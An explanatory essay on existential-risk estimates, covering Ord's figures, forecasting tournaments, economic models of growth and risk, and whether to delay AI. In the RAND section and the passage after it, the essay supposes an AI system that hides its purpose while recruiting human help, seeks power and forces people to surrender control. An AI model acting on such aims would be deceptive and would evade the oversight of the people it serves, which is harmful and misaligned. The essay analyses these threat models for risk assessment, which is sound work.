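Since the record settles so little, most estimates of human-made risk are personal judgements. Ord's are the best known. His table in *The Precipice* gives the chance that each danger will cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years:

| Danger | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
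| **All natural risks** | **1 in 10,000** |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| **All human-made risks** | **1 in 6** |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** |

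The total covers every kind of existential catastrophe, but people often describe it as the chance of extinction, as in the title of Steven Stern's *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023). A mistake elsewhere in *The Precipice* made the largest eruptions look ten times too frequent, but according to Ord's list of corrections on the book's website, he derived the table's supervolcano figure from the correct number.

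The consultancy Risk Frontiers sets out the calculation behind the 1 in 10 estimate for AI. In Ord's reading, the typical AI expert saw about a 50 per cent chance of smarter-than-human AI this century, and AI safety researchers saw an 80 per cent chance that people would stay in control of their future if it arrived. That leaves a 20 per cent chance of losing control, and half of that is 10 per cent. Both of Ord's inputs are opinions, and the first now looks low. If it were 95 per cent and the second stayed the same, the risk would be 19 per cent.

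Ord warns that his estimates show only the right order of magnitude and could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* objects that even this is too confident, and the objection seems right for AI and unforeseen technologies. It also points out that "unaligned AI" is ambiguous. Ord mostly discusses a system that seizes control, but he also mentions deliberate misuse and slowly growing dependence, and it is unclear whether his 1 in 10 estimate covers them.

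Ord's estimate of the total risk also assumes that people will respond to the danger. If they mostly didn't, he would put the risk at about one in three. He gave no new figures in his 2024 lecture because none had changed much, and he saw no clear rise or fall in the risk from pandemics or AI. One of his reasons for hope was that language models, unlike earlier game-playing systems, were not agents by nature. Developers have since turned them into agents that work alone for hours.

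A one in six risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.18 per cent a year, because 0.9982¹⁰⁰ is roughly five-sixths. This is about 1,600 times the lowest upper bound on natural risk. The even spread is a simplification, since the danger from building the first superintelligence would fall mostly in the years around its construction.

### What remains without AI

If the risks are independent, dividing the chance of avoiding all of them (five-sixths) by the chance of avoiding AI catastrophe (nine-tenths) gives the chance of avoiding the rest, which is 0.926. The risk without AI is therefore about 7 per cent. Combining the other rows of the table directly gives nearly 9 per cent, and the difference comes from Ord's rounding.

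Engineered pandemics and unforeseen technologies make up about three-quarters of that remainder. Most of the rest is in the "other" row, which includes nanotechnology and dystopias. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage together add a probability of only three in a thousand.

On these figures, existing technology had already created some existential danger before advanced AI, since three in a thousand is thirty times Ord's estimate for all natural risks. But most of the 7 per cent comes from technologies that people had not yet invented, or not yet perfected, when he wrote. Someone who accepts Ord's table should therefore think that a world without AI would be heading into serious danger more than already facing it. The evidence that existing weapons threaten civilizational devastation, which a few hundred warheads might cause, is much stronger than the evidence that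 they threaten existential catastrophe.

The 7 per cent is also not a forecast for a world without AI, because the risks are not independent. Some of the danger from engineered pandemics comes from the help AI might give an attacker. Without AI, that danger would disappear, but so would any help AI might give in making vaccines.

The pandemic figure is disputed. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that the philosopher David Thorstad thinks it far too high, and that an earlier study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie called the chance of extinction from an engineered disease "extremely low". Replacing 1 in 30 with 1 in 1,000 would cut the total without AI from nearly 9 per cent to under 6. Almost all of the remaining risk would come from unforeseen or highly speculative inventions, for which there is hardly any evidence.

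Views about such inventions also change over time. In an informal survey at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risk, the median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 19 per cent, close to Ord's total. But those experts gave nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent AI the same 5 per cent, and few researchers would rate the two equally today.

### Experts against superforecasters

The most careful attempt to collect such judgements is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar describes how 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-term questions, and 89 experts made forecasts, debated them in teams and revised them. The organizers paid them for accuracy where they could check it, and for persuading others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) reports the results. A catastrophe meant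 that more than 10 per cent of people died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 were left. These are the median forecasts for 2100:

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear war | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
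| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. People who agree on these estimates can still disagree about which technology is the most dangerous if some are thinking about mass death and others about extinction. The experts put the chance of extinction from engineered diseases at 1 per cent, and the superforecasters put it at 0.01 per cent. Ord's estimate for engineered diseases is more than three hundred times the superforecasters', though it covers existential catastrophe, which is slightly broader than extinction.

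The two groups were paid to argue for months but hardly moved closer together. Experts on a danger may overrate it, since people who think a risk is large are more likely to make a career of studying it. They may also have copied each other. The briefing on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, and four of them were exactly 5 per cent. The superforecasters may have relied too heavily on the past, which is usually a good guide but a poor one when something new happens.

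By 2025 the organizers could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. This happened in July 2025. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

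Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The most accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about extinction than the others. The results are a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' expectations about the speed of AI, but they don't settle how dangerous fast progress would be.

### The newest forecasts

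In May and June 2026 the same institute asked a panel of AI experts about catastrophes on the same scale. It described a slow future, in which AI is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's chance of a catastrophe caused by AI:

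| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

AI's results in mathematics fit the rapid future better than the slow one, though the rapid future also requires robots as capable as people. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 per cent if progress is rapid. The typical expert attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI, compared with about 30 per cent of the risk if progress is slow. Even experts on AI therefore expect much of the danger to come from other causes. Some objected to dividing the risk this way because they thought AI would play a part in almost any future catastrophe.

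These forecasts look lower than the 12 per cent that experts gave in 2022, but they don't show that experts have become less worried, because the panels were different and the new questions fixed the speed of progress in advance.

Other surveys give more alarming numbers, partly because they define catastrophe more loosely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025. They judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to have catastrophic results within five years if nobody did more to prevent them. With practical safety measures, only five risks passed that threshold (University of Queensland, 2026). But a "catastrophe" could be a million deaths, a worldwide collapse of democracy or financial losses of more than $100 billion. These figures are not comparable with Ord's, because even Hurricane Katrina did more than $100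 billion of damage.

ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe a survey that asked 2,778 published AI researchers to estimate the chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something equally bad. Between 38 and 51 per cent of them put the chance at 10 per cent or more, depending on the question's wording. If respondents held real beliefs about the chance of extinction, their answers should not vary that much with the wording.

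### Could AI kill everyone?

Forecasters can give a probability without explaining how the disaster would happen. In 2025 a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND, an American research organization, tried to work out that explanation. They asked whether AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered.

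The hypothesis held for nuclear weapons. Even if an AI system launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the team thought some people would probably survive the blast, fallout and nuclear winter. A few thousand survivors might be enough for the species to recover.

Disease was more worrying. A single pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, but the team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. The AI system would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, perhaps near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

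An AI system would need four things to cause human extinction: the intent to do so, control of the necessary weapons or factories, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and the ability to keep running after society collapsed. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build such a system, even by accident. He still opposes halting AI development, because people value its benefits and the danger is so uncertain.

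RAND's work is useful for assessing extinction risk, but extinction is only part of existential risk. An AI system that wanted power would not have to kill everyone, or even most people. In May 1940 the Dutch army surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam and Germany threatened to bomb other cities. If people permanently lost control of their future through a similar surrender, that would already be an existential catastrophe, and the AI system would have no need to hurry with anything further. RAND also examined only three routes to extinction, and a more intelligent system might find others. That possibility is a reason to doubt any firm upper limit on the risk, but it is not evidence that another route exists.

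### Pinker's objections

Pinker, who bet against Rees on biological catastrophe, attacked this way of thinking in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He argues that people judge how likely something is by how easily they can imagine it, so a writer can make the end of the world seem more likely by describing more ways it could happen, without offering any evidence. Confident predictions of doom have also failed. In 1960 the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow said it was certain that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years.

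The point about imagination applies to Ord's table, because more than half of its risk outside AI comes from the "unforeseen" and "other" rows. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) open *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* with Sagan's remark that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than others. They want researchers to choose their methods more critically and question experts in a more structured way. These changes would make the estimates more consistent but could not supply the missing evidence.

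Stern raises a related problem. A one-in-six chance has a clear meaning for a die, which anyone can roll many times, but there is only one human civilization. He suggests reading Ord's numbers as a ranking of dangers instead. This is safer, but a government deciding how much to spend also needs to know how likely the top-ranked danger is.

Defenders of the estimates reply that nobody can avoid making them. A government that spends nothing on a danger is treating it as negligible, whether or not an official writes down a number. Ord adds that someone who put the risk from AI at one in 100 instead of one in ten should still regard it as a global priority. His argument is persuasive at one in 100, but at one in a billion the same reasoning would let any imaginable disaster outrank problems that are killing people now.

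The superforecasters partly answer Pinker, because they earned their reputation by avoiding the errors he describes. After months of debate, they still put extinction by 2100 at 1 per cent, about a hundred times the lowest upper bound on natural risk. But they earned that reputation on questions that usually resolve within a year or two. A forecaster who can reliably tell a 20 per cent chance from a 30 per cent one may be unable to tell 1 per cent from 0.01 per cent.

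Pinker also warns that false alarms can be deadly. American fear of a nonexistent "missile gap" sped up the nuclear arms race, and fear of nonexistent Iraqi weapons helped justify the 2003 invasion. This is a strong argument against preventive wars and universal surveillance, which could do enormous harm if the estimates behind them were wrong, but a weak one against cleaner air in schools or faster detection of epidemics, which would save lives even if Ord's figures were a hundred times too high.

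## Whether faster progress raises or lowers total risk

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue that slowing technology down would usually make a catastrophe more likely, even if technology has made the world as dangerous as Ord's one-in-six estimate suggests. Trammell is an economist, and Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund. They note that people already live with nuclear weapons and the means to engineer diseases, so staying at the current level of technology is dangerous too.

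### Time spent in danger

Let δ be the hazard rate for human-made existential catastrophe, leaving natural risks aside. The chance that humanity never suffers one is:

S = exp(−∫ δ dt)

The integral adds up the hazard over all future years. If the total is 0.35, the chance of survival is e^(−0.35), or about 70 per cent. If the hazard never falls towards zero, the total grows without limit and catastrophe is certain sooner or later. Humanity can have a very long future only if the world eventually becomes much safer and keeps getting safer.

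Now suppose that the hazard depends only on the level of technology, *A*. Each level has its own hazard, whenever people reach it, and the time they spend there depends on how fast they are moving. The total can then be written as a sum over levels of technology instead of years:

∫ δ dt = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (dA/dt) dA

Doubling the speed, dA/dt, halves the time spent at every level and so halves the total. Suppose the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year for 100 years, then 0.5 per cent for 50 years, then zero. The total is 0.1 + 0.25, or 0.35. At double speed it is 0.175. The table gives the chance of survival, first without AI and then with a transition risk from building it:

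| | Normal speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|
| No AI transition risk | 70% | 84% |
| 10% AI transition risk at either speed | 63% | 76% |
| AI transition risk of 10% at normal speed, 24% at double speed | 63% | 63% |

In this model, people are better off on the faster path because they have to go through the dangerous stage anyway and get out of it sooner. They might still think speeding up was a mistake, since they reach that stage 50 years early and their yearly risk then rises fivefold. The advantage disappears if moving faster leaves people less prepared for AI and raises the risk of building it from 10 to about 24 per cent, as the last row shows.

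Stopping technological progress is the worst choice in the version without AI. If technology stayed at a level with an existential risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years would be 37 per cent, and the chance of surviving 10,000 would be less than one in 20,000. Going backwards would not help for long either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower at first, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

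### Why the danger might pass

So far, the hazard's fall to zero is only an assumption of the example. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect it to fall because richer people will pay more for safety. Economists use the term "Kuznets curve" for something that rises and then falls as a society grows richer. Simon Kuznets proposed the pattern for inequality, and others later applied it to pollution. A poor country may accept dirty air in exchange for factories, then clean it up once it can afford to.

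In their model, the hazard is:

δ = k · A^α · x^β

Here *x* is the share of possible consumption that people enjoy. They give up the rest for safety, for example by paying for disease monitoring or banning a profitable but dangerous product. The constant *k* sets the overall level of the hazard, α measures how strongly technology raises it, and β measures how strongly sacrificing consumption lowers it. At first people are too poor to give anything up, so *x* is 1 and the hazard rises with technology. Once they are rich enough, another holiday or television is worth less to them than a slightly better chance of staying alive, so they start to sacrifice consumption and the hazard falls.

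This works only if sacrifice is effective enough. β has to be larger than α, meaning people could lower the hazard by holding their consumption steady and putting all further growth into safety. The value of extra consumption also has to decline quickly, which economists measure with γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's welfare. When it is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and welfare can't rise above a certain level however rich the person becomes. In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if γ is above 1. The paper uses 1.5, which is in line with common estimates.

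They ran a simulation in which the hazard is now 0.1 per cent a year and begins to fall in about 25 years. The chance of surviving from now on was 65 per cent. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raised that chance by 0.7 percentage points, a small gain because it removes only ten years of low risk. The 65 per cent is an illustration rather than a forecast, since they chose several inputs to make the curve easy to see. Their simulated society spends nothing on safety until the hazard peaks, which they acknowledge is unappealing.

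An advantage of the model is that it doesn't assume people care much about the distant future. Even a fairly impatient government would eventually spend heavily on safety if it correctly weighed the costs and benefits for the people it served.

### When speed makes things worse

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample themselves. Suppose the hazard is *A*, the level of technology, multiplied by a safety factor of 1/(1 + *t*)², where *t* is time. The safety factor shrinks at the same rate however fast technology grows. If technology grows like (1 + *t*)^0.5, the total hazard over all time is finite and humanity may survive. If it grows like (1 + *t*)^1.5, the total is infinite, so the faster growth makes catastrophe certain.

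Faster progress can also raise total risk in the earlier example. Suppose the danger ends in year 150 because governments need that long to build the necessary institutions, however fast technology advances. If progress is twice as fast, people spend 50 years at an annual risk of 0.1 per cent and then 100 years at 0.5 per cent. Their chance of survival falls from 70 to 58 per cent.

The case for acceleration assumes that everything affecting the hazard speeds up together. Its authors accept that differential technological development, such as speeding up vaccines while discouraging ways to engineer diseases, might do more good than changing the speed of all research. Nielsen worries that AI will speed up discovery more than it speeds up institutions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that steering science for a few years could be quite valuable if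 transformative AI might arrive soon.

Bad policy could also prevent the hazard from falling. The Kuznets curve describes what a government should do if it acts for everyone, but each country has a reason to let others pay for safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) mentions this lack of coordination as a reason the curve might fail. It also models a hazard that keeps rising by the same amount each time consumption doubles, which makes an eventual catastrophe certain.

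In a 2019 online discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one reader of an early draft objected that even rich governments build dangerous weapons because they fear their rivals. The objection is serious, since the United States was the richest country in the world when it built most of its nuclear arsenal. Wealth did make people demand cleaner air and safer aeroplanes, but a country can clean its own air without worrying that a rival will take advantage. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in general terms that a policy failure would have to be severe and lasting to outweigh the benefits of growth. They also cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who think governments' response to existential risk is already far from what an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend.

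The argument changes again if the danger comes from trying new things rather than from having them. Suppose each of 100 risky experiments has a one in a thousand chance of ending civilization. The total risk is about 9.5 per cent whether people do them over ten years or a hundred. But experiments may be more dangerous when many happen at once, because regulators can't keep up and nobody has time to learn from one before starting the next. If the yearly risk rises with the square of the number of experiments per year, doubling the pace quadruples the yearly risk and halves the number of years, so the total risk doubles.

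In the authors' model, good policy can offset much of this, because a government facing more danger takes stronger precautions. But this result, which they call a limited lesson, assumes that one precaution can cover any number of experiments. That holds for monitoring sewage for new viruses, but not for protective equipment, which every laboratory has to buy for itself.

A simple calculation combines the two kinds of danger. Let *v* be the speed of progress, with today's speed set at 1. Over a given stretch of progress, state risk is proportional to *s/v*, because moving faster takes less time. If transition danger rises with the square of the speed, transition risk over the same stretch is proportional to *cv*. The sum is smallest when:

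v = √(s/c)

If state risk and transition risk are equal at today's speed, today's speed is the safest. If transition risk is four times as large as state risk, the safest speed is half of today's, and if it is a quarter as large, the safest speed is twice today's. The safest speed is zero only if the world's present condition is perfectly safe.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner adopted this framing in a December 2025 revision of their paper. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes them on the speed that minimizes risk: "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive." In their abstract, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write that this speed is "typically positive and may easily be high". This is more cautious than the 2024 version, which concluded that people worried about survival should often welcome technological advances. Even if the speed that minimizes risk is high, AI companies could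 be moving faster.

Some enthusiasts have ignored that difference. 2PM took the research as a case against slowing down in general, and Faster, please!'s *AI acceleration* ended by suggesting that slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk. The authors had warned that their argument gives no reason to oppose regulating risky technologies. In their model, the world becomes safe in large part through strict regulation.

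### Trading extinction risk for growth

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked how much extinction risk people should accept for higher living standards. In the main example of *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year, but each year of using it carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone.

Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. A 1 per cent chance of death therefore costs about 6 per cent of a year's consumption. This is less than the 10 per cent gain from using the AI, so using it is worthwhile. If the risk is 2 per cent, the cost is about 12 per cent, which exceeds the gain, and people should stop using it immediately.

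Even at 1 per cent they should stop eventually, because life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer. Once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, the cost equals the gain. How soon this happens depends on γ:

| γ | Years of using AI | Increase in consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

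Jones says he made up the yearly risks of 1 and 2 per cent, so the table can't be used to decide how long to use AI. It does show how much the risk a person would accept depends on their attitude to wealth. Someone who thinks each doubling of income matters as much as the last would accept a one in three chance of extinction, while someone with slightly more ordinary preferences would accept only a few per cent. When γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth would not justify a large gamble, because there is a limit to how much people can benefit from wealth.

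If AI cured cancer and heart disease, people would gain extra years of life, which do not lose their value in the way that extra goods do. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, calculates that even people with γ at 3 would accept a 25 per cent risk of extinction if AI halved death rates.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) takes this reasoning further. It compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", where the condition is ageing and disease. Suppose a person has 40 years left and would have 400 if superintelligence went well. Even with a 50 per cent chance that it kills everyone at once, that person would live another 200 years on average. Bostrom concludes that a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many cases he favours moving quickly to human-level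 AI and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026).

He counts only people who are alive now. When he posted the working paper online, he said he had also meant to analyse how to minimize existential risk, but left that out to limit the paper's length. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, calls the position abhorrent in present circumstances. Haggstrom is 58, which makes him one of the people the surgery is supposed to help, but he thinks AI might kill him before he is 65.

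The disagreement is partly about how much weight to give future generations. A 30-year delay would deprive many people now alive of their chance at a much longer life. Someone who gives future generations as much weight as Parfit did would accept that delay for even a slightly better chance of human survival. Neither calculation is mistaken, and better forecasts of AI would not resolve this difference in values.

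Jones also considers spending money to make AI safer, which is less drastic than stopping or gambling. He ran 10 million simulations with different guesses about the risk and how much spending would reduce it. The best amount averaged 8 per cent of national income, though in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was too small or spending reduced it too little. For these figures, he assumed that people care only about themselves. For comparison, he estimates that Americans in effect spent 4 per cent of national income to reduce a 0.3 per cent risk of dying from Covid.

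### Is there a time of perils?

The case for speed depends on the time of perils coming to an end. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that people have asserted this much more often than they have defended it. He also shows how much depends on it. Suppose each century of human life has the same value and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future, measured in centuries, is:

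(1 − r) / r

The future is worth four centuries at a risk of 20 per cent a century, and 999 centuries at 0.1 per cent. Halving the risk for this century alone adds half a century of value in either case, so a higher risk does not make reducing it more important. Even permanently halving a 20 per cent risk would raise the value of the future only from four centuries to nine.

Reducing risk this century is worth far more if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent a century for two centuries and 0.1 per cent after that. The expected future is then about 641 centuries long, and halving this century's risk adds about 80. Much of the urgency in arguments like Ord's comes from the belief that the risk will fall, and very little from the size of the present danger.

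Harris (2023), in *Summary*, sets out how Thorstad answers three reasons for expecting the risk to fall:

- People may become wiser. Thorstad replies that nobody has explained precisely how this would cut the risk so far. Governments are unlikely to become much more patient than their voters, for example.
- People may settle other planets. This would help against asteroids, but probably not against engineered diseases or AI systems with the wrong aims, which could travel too.
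- Richer societies may buy safety, as the Kuznets curve predicts. Thorstad considers this the best of the three. He objects that the early version of the model blamed the danger on consumption rather than technology, that more spending might not be enough, and that real governments may not behave as the model recommends.

The authors reply that their current model is robust to his criticism. They have largely dealt with his first point about the Kuznets curve, because technology now raises the hazard directly in the model. On his second point, they assume but do not show that sacrifice can reduce the hazard faster than technology raises it. They concede the third, since their result depends on good policy. They have shown that a time of perils would make economic sense, which is more than Sagan offered but far from evidence that the world is in one.

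Thorstad deliberately leaves out AI, and one reader of Harris's summary objected that AI is the main reason most people believe in a time of perils. Another reader, Wei Dai, expected the risk to fall once people have discovered nearly everything there is to discover, because no new technology could then surprise them and they could build defences against the dangers they knew about. He thought, though, that there was perhaps a 20 per cent chance that some threat would have no affordable defence. Carl Shulman's reasons for expecting the risk to fall, collected in *Duration of the time of perils*, include AI systems that could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

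The danger might plausibly end in these ways, but they are a long way off, and reaching them would mean developing the riskiest inventions first. An AI police force of that kind could also enforce a permanent tyranny.

If the risk never falls, humanity will eventually die out at any speed of progress, but the speed affects how long it lasts. Suppose the hazard in the earlier example stays at 0.5 per cent a year forever instead of dropping to zero. Humanity can then expect to last about 276 more years at normal speed and 239 at double speed. If technology stopped today, with the hazard at 0.1 per cent, humanity could expect 1,000. People who doubt that the risk will ever fall therefore have good reason to slow or stop progress, while those who are confident that it will fall have reason to speed progress up.

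### How long to wait for AI

The practical dispute is about whether to delay the most powerful AI by a few years. Few people propose changing the speed of all technology for 150 years. Each year of delay would give developers another year to make AI safe. If AI would end the other dangers, each year of delay would also mean another year of exposure to them.

On Ord's figures, the risk from everything except AI is about 7 per cent a century, or 0.07 per cent a year. If building AI now carries a 10 per cent risk, a year's delay only has to reduce that risk to 9.9 per cent to improve the chance of survival. Suppose each year of preparation removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk, so that it falls from 10 per cent to 9, then 8.1. Each further year of delay would then improve the chance of survival for about 25 years, or for only seven or eight if the other dangers came to 0.5 per cent a year.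 If AI would do nothing to reduce the other dangers, waiting would not increase the total risk.

This arithmetic favours patience, but it assumes that the world is no more dangerous during the wait. Companies already run powerful AI systems, and those may pose a state risk of their own. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses a scenario with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe during the last stage of AI development, which lasts 18 months at full speed. Half of the total hazard comes from having dangerous models in the world and half from building stronger ones. If the stage took twice as long and developers learned nothing useful in the extra time, the chance of catastrophe would rise to about 88 per cent. To bring it back to 75 per cent, they would have to use the extra time to cut the total hazard by a third. The 75 per cent figure is a judgement by the AI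 Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is far above most estimates.

Delay may also let a less careful developer take the lead. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that giving competing firms more resources always makes human-level AI arrive sooner, but can raise or lower the risk.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, considers a regulator who wants to keep the risk of losing control of AI to about 1 per cent a month without delaying any stage of development by more than a year, roughly the time a rival might need to catch up. In one plan, the leading company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development schedule up to a year late. Computing power doubles every six months in this scenario, so after a year's delay, work that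 would have used half the company's computing power needs only an eighth. The company can use much of the rest for safety.

If safety research is only just productive enough for this plan to meet both limits, the plan cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. But no plan can meet both limits unless safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. If the reduction is large, a short delay would sacrifice less than most other protections, but if it is tiny, developers could wait for years and still face almost the same danger.
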